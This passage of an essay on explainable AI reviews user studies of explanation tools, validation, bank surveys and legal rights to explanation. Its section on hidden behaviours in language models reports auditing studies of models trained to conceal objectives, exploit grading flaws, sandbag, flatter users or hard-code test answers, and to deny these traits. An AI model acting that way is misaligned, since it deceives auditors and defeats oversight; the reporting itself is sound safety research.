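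*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this, using a different measure to argue that some tools may detect cues the user doesn't know about. That measure also compares explanations of flawed and sound models, so it shows that the explanations differ in a usable way. A person with only one model, and no sound version to compare it with, would still have to notice the difference.

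The message headers in the newsgroup case were plainly irrelevant to atheism, regardless of which tool was used to find them. If a network relies on background blur, a heat map would colour the background, but a viewer could think of many reasons for that.

### Hidden behaviours in language models

With language models, researchers train a habit into a model and challenge someone to find it. In an auditing game that Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025, four teams searched a model for an objective that its makers had trained it to pursue and conceal. Three of the teams found that the model was exploiting flaws in the system that graded its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes this result and a less encouraging one, also from 2025, in which auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify those that were underperforming on purpose.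 Games with people are hard to repeat because a team that has learned the answer can't play again.

*AuditBench* replaces the teams with an AI agent, so that researchers can run the game thousands of times. Sheshadri and colleagues planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy of Llama 3.3 70B. Some copies flattered their users, some quietly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess to it, which made 56 models. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

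| Addition to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Target continues raw text; a helper model writes many varied openings | 58.0% |
| Target writes the user's next message; same help | 53.2% |
| Target continues an answer begun for it; same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
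| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

Allowing ten guesses makes the test lenient, because a list of ten common bad habits would probably include "flattery" without any investigation. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing tools than as rates of detection.

The most successful tools worked without access to the target's internals. Tools that read or alter those internals raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. SAEs gave little benefit on any group.

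SAEs had one clear success, when the planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. In 16 runs on one model, the agent found the behaviour once with chat alone and 8 times with an SAE, because it could use features related to governance and criticism of government to decide what to ask about. But the SAE was still a poor choice of tool here, since the agent found the behaviour 14 times with activation oracles and 15 times with each of two outside methods.

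This agrees with other comparisons. Korznikov and colleagues cite two studies from 2025, Google DeepMind's negative results and the benchmark AxBench, as evidence that SAEs underperform on practical tasks. In the audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, SAEs did not reliably help, but prose descriptions of activations did. Looking inside models can still help, since Shone and Dunlap got useful results from plain neurons. But the case against paying for an SAE when a cheaper method is available has become stronger.

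The agent was partly responsible for the failure. In a model trained to cheat on programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code, the SAE revealed a learned feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Despite this strong hint, the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. When it could read Petri's transcripts, it questioned the target about a third as often and pursued the transcripts' themes, such as self-preservation. Agents given the raw-text method without a helper did not use it at all in two thirds of their runs. The tools might therefore rank differently with a better investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far from the strongest model now available.

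### From planted flaws to natural ones

Planting a flaw in a model lets researchers prove that a tool missed something, which they can't do with an ordinary model. The hospital tag controlled more than 85% of the predictions researchers tested it on, yet most people who saw heat maps still didn't reject the network. It would be odd to trust the same maps to reveal a fainter cue.

Success on planted behaviours carries over less well to naturally flawed models. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow extra training changes a small, fairly readable part of a model's internals, while a habit formed over the whole of training could be spread more widely. Their results also depended heavily on how the behaviours were planted. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, though both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Nobody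 knows which group, if either, a naturally flawed model would resemble.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and uses a tool that never raises false alarms. If the tool detects 58% of such flaws and finds none in this model, the chance of a flaw falls to about 30%. If it detects only 22%, the chance falls to 44%. The auditor has to take the detection rate from tests on flaws that someone else designed.

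The assumption about false alarms is also optimistic. All 56 models in *AuditBench* had something planted in them, and the agent was told this in its instructions, so its success rate doesn't show how often it would report a fault in a sound model. Some of the tools encourage false alarms, since models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent then investigated them. Llama also presumably had quirks of its own before anyone added to them, and the benchmark would have marked the agent wrong for finding one of those.

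## Experiments with people who use explanations

A faithful explanation does not help someone who misreads it or trusts it without checking. Most of the people who saw heat maps of a flawed dog-breed classifier did not reject the classifier, but about half of them had never trained a model, so professionals might do better.

### Eleven data scientists and six planted problems

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested how professional data scientists use explanation tools in *Interpreting Interpretability*. They interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work, built those problems into American census records from 1994, and trained models on the altered data to predict who earned more than $50,000. Eleven data scientists then received the data, a model and one explanation tool, and answered questions about them. Six used InterpretML's additive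 glassbox model, and five used SHAP charts of a model made of decision trees.

For one of the problems, the researchers changed the ages of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average, as badly designed software might do with missing values. This added many well-paid 38-year-olds to the data, and the model's predictions spiked at that age. Four of the eleven participants remarked on it. Another saw the spike and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

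| Problem | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with 38 | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded in two columns | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours cut into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Data from 1994 applied to the present | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases (20 wrong predictions) to improve the model from | 8 of 11 |

Participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, while rating their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. The marking was generous, since any sign of confusion or wish to test further counted as finding a problem. The average also overstates how much the charts helped, because data scientists could find two of the problems without them. The researchers asked directly whether a model from 1994 would work today, and they asked for improvements based on 20 errors, which most participants recognised as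 too few. Participants had to spot the other four problems in the charts, and they did so 11 times out of a possible 44.

Two participants instead stopped trusting the tools. One could not work out how SHAP calculated its scores and wanted to go back and check every answer. Kaur and colleagues class this as under-use, but it looks like a sensible reaction to not understanding a chart.

The researchers also surveyed 197 data scientists using the same data, models and tools. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the names of the input features so that the least important appeared to be the most important, and vice versa. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they took in some of what the charts showed. But the survey did not detect that they were more likely to voice suspicion or less willing to deploy the model. Across all groups, about two thirds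 rated the model as ready for use. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the score on a single-prediction chart measured, and more than half showed no understanding of it.

People who used the glassbox model read their charts more accurately and with less effort than people who used SHAP. They were also more doubtful of the model when the names were scrambled. This supports Rudin's preference for readable models. However, the two groups saw different models and differently designed charts, so the advantage may not come entirely from the glassbox approach.

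### The same questions without a tool

Everyone in those two studies had an explanation tool, so neither could show whether people would have done better without one. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues added that comparison in *Interpretability Gone Bad* (2024). They gave 119 practitioners a version of the same census data and five multiple-choice questions, such as which age range was most likely to have a high income. One group had only a model and a programming notebook and had to write or find the code for most charts, though hints were available. The others had static charts or an interactive dashboard.

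| Group | Minutes on the questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation tool | 19.7 | 59% |
| Glassbox charts | 3.9 | 44% |
| SHAP charts | 4.6 | 42% |
| Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard | 3.3 | 41% |
| Google's What-If Tool | 4.6 | 42% |

Dashboard users answered as quickly and as badly as people with static charts, although the researchers had expected the dashboards to make people think for longer and answer better. Dashboard users also reported about as much mental effort as people with no tool, and one complained of "a ton of colors + words + toggles".

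The scores are worse than they look, because two of the five options for each question counted as correct and someone choosing at random would average 40%. The researchers' explanation is that people settle for the first answer that seems good enough. They had written one wrong option to match the most obvious thing in a chart, another to match a common belief about income, and the last to match neither. In the SHAP group, a third of the wrong answers were of this last kind, the same share that guessing would produce, so some participants may have clicked through without thinking about the questions.

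People who had to produce their own charts spent at least four times as long with the data, and might have scored well for that reason alone. The other group's lower scores may therefore be due to less time with the data rather than to the charts themselves. Either explanation gives some cause for concern to a manager who introduces a dashboard to save time.

Experience may help, though the evidence is mixed. In the 2020 survey, people who had worked with machine learning for longer were less willing to deploy the model. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, watched 12 experts and 11 novices explore passenger records from the *Titanic* with SHAP. The novices got 80.9% of the questions right and the experts 74.2%, but chance could easily explain the difference in groups this small.

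Experts and novices differed more in their working habits than in their scores. Experts started with a guess about the data, wrote their own code to test it and used SHAP as a secondary check. Novices relied entirely on the SHAP charts to explain the data, but they also read the charts more closely and went back to them before answering. The experts' caution was sometimes misplaced, as several blamed SHAP for faults in the data or the model, and only two recognised that the charts had helped to expose those faults. The participants were all between 21 and 30, so the study provides little evidence about people with decades of practice.

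### A visible model and two odd flats

SHAP charts are an extra layer between the reader and the model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people do better when they can see the model itself, in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the selling prices of flats in New York with help from a model that multiplies each fact about a flat by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Some saw the weights and others saw only the model's prediction. The model used either two facts (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Everyone saw the same flats, with all eight facts about each, and the same predictions, so any difference between the groups could only come from how the model was presented.

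The last two flats in the first experiment had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them too high. If a model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, it will value a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same flat with one, which is more than most buyers would pay. Participants who could see the weights had enough information to notice this problem.

People who saw the two-fact model with its weights guessed the model's predictions most accurately. They did not follow its predictions more closely on ordinary flats, although doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate. On the two unusual flats, people who could see the weights corrected the model's mistake less than people who could not.

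The researchers suspected that the weights distracted people from the flat, and later experiments support this. In one, participants gave their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In another, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared for participants who saw a note pointing out that the flat was unusual. A dashboard could include both aids without explaining anything about the model.

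These participants were members of the public doing a short online task, and an estate agent would probably have noticed three bathrooms and one bedroom without help. The result still counts against the view that transparency can only help, because the explanation described the model completely and accurately.

### Reading more into a chart than it contains

People can miss what a chart shows, and they can also infer something from it that it doesn't show. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) gave 200 people in the United Kingdom, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning, faithful explanations of simple medical models. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement but not the other, which was about a related matter.

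One chart ranked input features by their overall importance to a model that predicted diabetes. A reader can use such a chart to check the claim "Glucose is the most important factor," but not "Raising a person's BMI and insulin would raise the predicted risk." The bars, like those on explainerdashboard's first screen, show how much a feature matters but not whether raising it would raise or lower the predicted risk.

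When asked about what an explanation did show, participants were right 68% of the time with the importance chart, 85% with a map of how the prediction changed as two input features varied, 53% with counterfactuals and 50% with a description of the model's structure. On statements the explanation left open, they did worst with the importance chart and the map, the two explanations they had found easiest. They did best with counterfactuals, but only 39% recognised that the matter was open, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three possible answers.

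When shown the importance chart or the description of the model's structure, people who invented an answer were more confident than those who correctly said they could not tell. An applicant who misreads a bar chart this way would have no reason to ask for help.

A stricter test of understanding is whether someone can predict what the model will do. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed 64 people examples of an image classifier's successes and failures, then asked whether it would recognise the cat or horse in a new picture. People who saw heat maps on the examples were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people who did not, a difference of less than one correct answer over the test's 14 pictures. The heat maps did help people name some details the classifier responded to, but someone who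 knows that it uses rails to identify trains still doesn't know how much rail a picture must show for it to do so.

### Persuasion and overreliance

In hospitals and banks, the user usually has to decide whether to accept an output rather than predict it. Accepting a wrong one is called overreliance, and an average score can hide it. For a yes-or-no decision, a user's accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a_{\text{right}} + (1-p)\,(1 - a_{\text{wrong}})$$

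where *p* is the share of the model's outputs that are right, and the two *a*'s are how often the user accepts right and wrong outputs.

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and a doctor accepts 70% of its outputs, without being able to tell the good ones from the bad. The doctor's accuracy is 62%. If an impressive-looking chart with no useful information leads the doctor to accept 90% of the outputs, accuracy rises to 74%. A study that reported only this figure would make the chart look like a success. But the doctor now accepts 90% of the model's mistakes instead of 70%, and could reach 80% accuracy by accepting every output.

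*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations improved accuracy, but it acknowledges that the study included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. In such a study, any explanation that makes people more likely to accept the advice will improve their accuracy.

In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) deliberately gave clinicians some wrong AI advice. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without.

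Clinicians' accuracy rose 2.9 percentage points above their own baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions, and 4.4 points when they also saw explanations. With a deliberately biased model, accuracy fell by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The bias was visible in these heat maps. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes maps that plainly marked irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Any clinician knows that low bone density is not a sign of pneumonia, but presumably many did not infer from a coloured patch on an X-ray that the model was relying on the patient's age.

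Good studies in medical imaging have found similar results, but they are rare. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) rated only eight studies, 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans first without AI, then with an AI's prediction, then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heat map, but the second increase was not statistically significant. In another of the eight, a survey, 97 clinicians rated heat maps highly for clarity and trust. Such ratings can't replace a test of accuracy, because people can become more confident without becoming more accurate, as the fraud analysts did.

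The broadest evidence comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The doctor who scored 74% with a model that scored 80% alone fits this pattern. Adding explanations made no measurable difference. An average over so many tasks and tools could hide some explanations that work well, such as the one described next.

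### Explanations that make checking cheap

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked people to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw only the exit it recommended, while others also saw its route. In easy mazes, seeing the route made little difference, since people could solve the maze themselves. In hard mazes, it reduced overreliance, because checking whether the route crosses a wall is much quicker than searching the whole maze.

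The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against what they stand to gain, and accept the answer when the effort outweighs the gain. This fits most of the failures above without assuming that anyone was foolish. Naqvi and colleagues, in a summary of such work, likewise say that overreliance depends on the difficulty of the task, the clarity of the explanation and people's incentives.

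If an AI's route through a maze reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer is right, however the AI found it. A SHAP chart for a loan applicant only describes how the model arrived at 0.60, so someone could confirm every bar without learning whether the applicant will repay. A caseworker can check a counterfactual by typing the changed details into a "what if" screen and seeing the decision flip within seconds. This confirms that the counterfactual is true of the model, but not that the model is right about the applicant.

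Some medical explanations are more like the maze. If a heat map marks a hairline fracture that a radiologist had overlooked, she can look at the spot and see the fracture, so it hardly matters whether the map is faithful. It is best to judge these tools by how well they point to evidence. They will help less with things nobody can see, such as a patient's risk of dying within a year.

### Users of tools for language models

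Very little evidence shows whether tools for examining the inside of language models help the people who use them. Apart from auditing games, in which small teams of specialists looked for planted behaviour, the main recent studies are two from 2026. They had a total of 79 participants, none of whom had to catch a model making a mistake.

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a website that shows heat maps, internal representations of tasks and circuit graphs for OLMo-2, an open model with seven billion weights. Another model explains each chart in plain language. Eighteen computer-science students used the website for about an hour and answered three questions on each type of analysis. Novices scored 95%, and the most experienced users scored 100%.

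Eidt and Feldhus take the small gap as a sign that the site lowered barriers for beginners. It may have, but the questions may also have been easy, and nobody answered them without the written accounts. With only 18 people, nearly all of them close to full marks, the study was unlikely to detect any effect of experience.

The site also checks the claims in its written explanations, and 87% to 100% of them passed, depending on the type of analysis. These checks mostly compare the text with the data behind the chart, so a claim can pass and still be false of OLMo-2 if the chart misrepresents the model. In interviews, students praised the interactive views but found the main circuit graph overwhelming.

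The other study is more careful, and its result is inconclusive. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) lets beginners experiment on a large model by dragging and dropping. A user enters two unfinished sentences, one about which city the Eiffel Tower is in and one about the Colosseum, then drags one layer's activation from the first sentence onto the second. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the activation contained information the answer depended on.

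Of the 61 participants, 32 used PatchLens and 29 used Transformer Explainer, an established teaching site. Afterwards, PatchLens users answered an average of 7.4 of 13 questions correctly, and Transformer Explainer users answered 8.7. Given the spread of scores, the true difference could be anything from almost three questions in favour of Transformer Explainer to a third of a question in favour of PatchLens. The two groups rated their own understanding about equally.

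PatchLens did change what people tried. Twenty-one of its 32 users wrote a prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 others, and they reported somewhat less mental strain. The quiz covered how language models work in general, for example that they produce text one token at a time, so a person could do well on it without knowing why a chatbot gave a particular answer.

In an earlier workshop for the same project, thirteen philosophy students tried the logit lens. Afterwards, one with a computing background said, "I think I understand a lot less about how LLMs work". The students whose confidence fell were those who had been most confident at the start. If they had been overconfident, the workshop may have helped them in a way that a quiz would not measure, but thirteen students are too few to establish this.

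### The case for validation instead

If explanations so often fail to help, perhaps users should rely instead on evidence that the model works. The philosopher Alex John London made this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without an agreed explanation of how it works. London argues that they were right to, because trials can show that a treatment works even when nobody knows the mechanism. Medicine also has a long record of plausible mechanisms that turned out to be wrong, so requiring explanations could lead people to choose a worse model because its explanation sounds plausible.

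Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reached a similar conclusion by examining the tools themselves in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but the doctor has to supply the reason, usually by assuming that the model relied on the same features a doctor would. Ghassemi and her colleagues think current methods are unlikely to provide reliable reassurance about a decision for an individual patient, and recommend thorough validation on varied groups of patients instead. They think explanations can still help developers look for faults.

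Jabbour's results, published two years later, are close to what this argument predicts. Proper validation of the biased model would have shown that it did badly on the affected patients, and the hospital could have rejected it before any clinician saw a heat map.

The main reply is that validation covers only the cases someone thought to collect. Testing on held-out posts did not reveal that the newsgroup classifier relied on message headers, but LIME's bar charts did. A validation set can also miss rare cases by chance. If one patient in 10,000 has a condition that the model gets wrong, a validation set of 5,000 has a 61% chance of containing no such patient. If it contains one, the extra error will not visibly change the average.

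Drugs have the same weakness, so regulators monitor patients after approval. London's comparison therefore supports continued checking as well as a good trial. It is less reassuring for software than for aspirin, because last year's validation can become outdated if a hospital replaces its scanner or starts seeing different patients.

The reply shows that validation leaves a gap, but the experiments give little reason to think that explanations fill it for someone making decisions about one patient after another. Explanations are more promising during development. A developer who sees a strange bar can collect cases to test the suspicion, and the test works even if the bar doesn't accurately reflect the model's reasoning. For users, the experiments with flats suggest a simpler tool, which is a warning that a case is unlike the ones the model was tested on. Such a warning covers some of the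 cases that validation misses and doesn't require explaining the model's reasoning.

### What a one-hour task leaves out

Nearly all of these participants were using an unfamiliar tool on someone else's problem. Sessions lasted from about 13 minutes in Xuan's study to a little over an hour in Naqvi's. Kaur and colleagues say that following people for longer might give different results. Unlike someone in a single session with a stranger's notebook, a bank analyst who sees SHAP charts every day may learn that one column is always unreliable, and can ask the colleague who built the model about a spike at age 38.

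People could also be worse at catching a model's mistakes in daily work than in the laboratory. The clinicians in Jabbour's study saw the biased model within a handful of cases, while a model in real use may be right hundreds of times in a row, and people who have had no reason to doubt it tend to stop checking. Participants in an experiment also suspect that someone is testing them. A caseworker with forty loan applications to clear in a morning has less time to be suspicious, though unlike a study volunteer she may have to answer for a bad loan.

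Researchers are also finding it harder to be sure who takes part. Naqvi and colleagues first recruited through public forums and received 400 responses with high scores on a test of AI knowledge. In interviews, they found that most of these people knew much less than their scores implied and were using generative AI during the study. The researchers threw out that round and recruited again through people they trusted. With only an online survey, they would have been much less likely to discover the problem.

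## Surveys, field studies and legal duties to explain

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Umang Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about fifty people from roughly thirty organisations. They found that explanations were often read by colleagues of the people who produced them. Most of the explanation tools in use served the engineers who had built the model and wanted to debug it. The people affected by the model's decisions saw much less of these tools, although advocates of explainable AI often justify it as transparency for those people.

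This imbalance makes some sense, since a developer can investigate a strange bar on a chart, while a refused applicant can do very little with it. But it also means a company can truthfully call its models explainable when it has only a debugging aid.

### Builders, breakers and consumers

For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners, five of them in banking or finance, at 20 companies. The paper describes three roles: model builders, who make the model; model breakers, who look for ways it could go wrong; and model consumers, who use its output. People in these roles compare their ideas of how the model works while planning, building and deploying it.

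The interviewees wanted explanations to build trust between colleagues as well as trust in the model. A credit officer who sees that a data scientist's chart matches her own experience may be more willing to work with him. She may also know why a model shouldn't predict a spike in earnings at age 38, a prediction that most data scientists in the census experiment failed to question. However, colleagues can agree about an explanation that misrepresents how the model works, so their agreement is better evidence about their working relationship than about the model.

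Hong and colleagues found their first interviewees among their own industry contacts and asked them to suggest others. Seventeen of the 22 interviewees described themselves as data scientists or machine-learning engineers, so the study mainly reports what people who build models think everyone else needs.

Alexandra Zytek and colleagues at MIT worked more closely with people who use a model but did not build it. For *Sibyl* (2021), they designed a tool with child-welfare screeners, who decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect need an investigation. The tool showed how much each fact about a case had contributed to a risk score. Such attributions can suit decision-makers when designers adapt them to the job. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (2022), also by Zytek and colleagues, adds that a model is only as interpretable as its input features. For example, developers often rescale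 income so that the average is zero. A caseworker who reads "income −1.3" learns much less than one who reads "£14,000 a year, well below most applicants", even if the bar showing income's contribution is the same length in both cases.

### What British financial firms say they understand

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulate British finance, have asked firms how well they understand their AI. The Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) covers 118 firms. Of those using AI or planning to do so within three years, 34% claimed "complete understanding" of the technology and 46% claimed "partial understanding". Among firms already using AI, 81% used some explanation method. The most common were general rankings of input features, at 72%, and SHAP, at 64%.

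These percentages are of different totals, but they correspond to about 72 firms with explanation methods and about 34 that claimed to understand their AI fully. At least half the firms with explanation methods therefore did not claim full understanding.

The regulators attribute firms' partial understanding largely to models bought from outside suppliers. This is closer to secrecy, Burrell's first source of opacity, than to the difficulty of following a large calculation. A bank can often run SHAP on a bought model, since the method needs only inputs and outputs, but the results don't show what data the supplier trained the model on or whether the supplier has changed it recently.

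Firms' claims to understand their models completely also deserve some doubt. Gradient boosting, which adds up the results of many decision trees, was the most common type of model in the survey, with 32% of reported uses. A firm that knows exactly what such a model is for, how well it performs and how its engineers trained it may say it understands the model completely. In Creel's terms, the firm would understand the algorithm that produced the model but perhaps not the one the model learned.

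Self-reports are more useful for questions a firm can answer from its records, such as how many systems it runs and who supplied them, than for questions about how well it understands those systems. People judge their own understanding badly, as the data scientists in the census experiment did. Firms answering a regulator also have a reason to look competent, which makes the 46% who admitted to partial understanding more believable than the 34% who claimed to understand everything.

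The 64% for SHAP is a share of firms, not of models. The median large British bank in the survey had 39 uses of AI, and a bank that ran SHAP on one of them would presumably count the same as a bank that ran it on all 39. The figure also doesn't show whether anyone acted on the charts.

DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports on a newer edition of the survey, published in October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms considered highly material to their business, up from 35% in 2024. For 34% of respondents, limited transparency into external systems was a major constraint on adopting them. The regulators warn against close comparisons between editions because the firms and the questions have changed, but reliance on outside suppliers, the main cause of partial understanding in 2024, seems to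 have continued.

Generative AI, which includes chatbots and other language models, now accounts for 56% of reported systems. The closest category in 2024, large general-purpose models, made up 17% of uses. The SHAP charts used for tables of customer data are a poor fit for systems that write text, so the most popular tools of 2024 probably suit a smaller share of the systems firms run today.

The 2026 survey also found that 94% of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews.

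Some regulatory staff doubt the standard tools. *Explainability in machine learning* (2026), a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, argues that a key assumption behind SHAP, LIME and partial dependence plots distorts the explanations they give. A firm could report using all three and still have the same distortion in each.

EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026) covers a survey of 300 bank executives in 31 countries, 63% of whom said they would consider a less transparent AI system if it performed better. Only 18% said their banks had fully operational governance processes for AI models. SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI to banks, sponsored the survey, and considering a less transparent system does not commit a bank to using one. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that banks will choose glassbox models unprompted.

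People who receive explanations can also misjudge them. The FCA's research note *Credit where credit is due*, on explaining AI's role in credit decisions, examined whether consumers could recognise errors. It recommends testing the decisions people make in a realistic setting instead of relying only on the attitudes they report. The same advice would improve surveys of banks. For example, a regulator could give a firm's staff a model with a planted fault and see whether they find it.

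### Reading a language model's internals at Barclays

Banks that use language models need explanations other than bar charts of factors such as income and debt. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), a paper by Barclays staff writing in their own names, proposes tools that examine the model's internals and tries them on credit risk analysis, detecting bias and controlling hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up).

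The paper uses logit attribution, activation patching and sparse autoencoders. Logit attribution measures how much each part of the network added to the score of a possible next word. Activation patching copies internal activity from one run into another, as PatchLens users did. Some of this work is observation, in which an analyst only reads the activity, and some is intervention, in which she changes it.

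According to the paper, intervening inside the model can adjust its outputs while preserving transparency, and can greatly reduce the need for manual work. That seems optimistic, because such tools performed unevenly in the auditing tests with planted behaviours. A bank that adjusted a lending assistant this way would need to retest it.

Barclays staff have continued with the approach. *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026) presents an October podcast in which the two Barclays analysts discuss their method for monitoring AI by examining its internals. *Barclays built a risk framework for GenAI from scratch* describes a firm-wide system that the bank introduced in the first quarter of 2026. The system includes 35 controls, and eleven teams help to assess uses of generative AI.

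Internal monitoring could warn a bank, for example, that a model is responding to an applicant's ethnicity, before anyone sees a pattern in its decisions. That would be valuable even if the tool missed many other faults. But the warning would go to the bank's staff, and applicants would still have to rely on the law to get an explanation.

### A ten-euro phone contract

The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in court papers as CK. An automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. CK asked for an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

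The company told CK that it had given some of her socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that indicated very good credit standing. The assessment that led to the refusal had reached the opposite result. CK's short, readable explanation therefore didn't match the decision, a problem that can arise even without a neural network.

An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value the company assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to see a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so she could check the company's account.

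In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must let them understand which of their data the company used. It must also be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The company cannot refuse to give an explanation because the calculation is complicated.

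For credit profiles, the judges suggested that a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result, which is much closer to a counterfactual.

The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation, though the judgment doesn't discuss SHAP or any other post-hoc method. A stand-in model that only matched the outputs would not meet that requirement. The judges asked for an account that is true but limited, which the mathematical results on explanation do not rule out.

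CK could not check such an account herself without seeing more of the system. If a company claims that the details are trade secrets, it must show them to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The authority or court can therefore check the company's explanation even when the applicant can't. The judges held that EU law does not allow a rule like Austria's, which normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

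The right covers decisions made solely by automated processing. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes an earlier judgment, from 2023, that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The judgment makes it harder for a lender that buys a score to argue that the score is only advice.

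### Three articles of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 13 requires the maker of such a system to design it so that a bank using it can interpret and properly use its output. The maker must also supply instructions that cover matters such as accuracy and known risks.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 86 gives a person affected by certain decisions a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, it also covers decisions that are not fully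 automated, but it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

A dashboard could help with the first two, mainly through its performance and "what if" screens, but the screens alone do not ensure oversight. The clinicians in Jabbour's study had heat maps and still followed a biased model. A bank would therefore have a better case under Article 14 if it could show that its staff catch wrong scores and have the authority to overrule them.

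Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, Articles 13, 14 and 86 were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal did not postpone Article 86, which is in a separate chapter.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

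For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which puts it into practice, have required American lenders that refuse a credit application to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. A lender can't just say that she failed to reach the required score.

The official commentary on the regulation says that giving an applicant more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding "too short". But it must disclose the actual reasons, even if the applicant may not see how they relate to repaying a loan.

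The commentary also suggests ways to pick the reasons from a scoring system. One is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed. Another is to use the average for all applicants instead. Choosing between these averages is like choosing a baseline for SHAP, though neither method was written with SHAP in mind.

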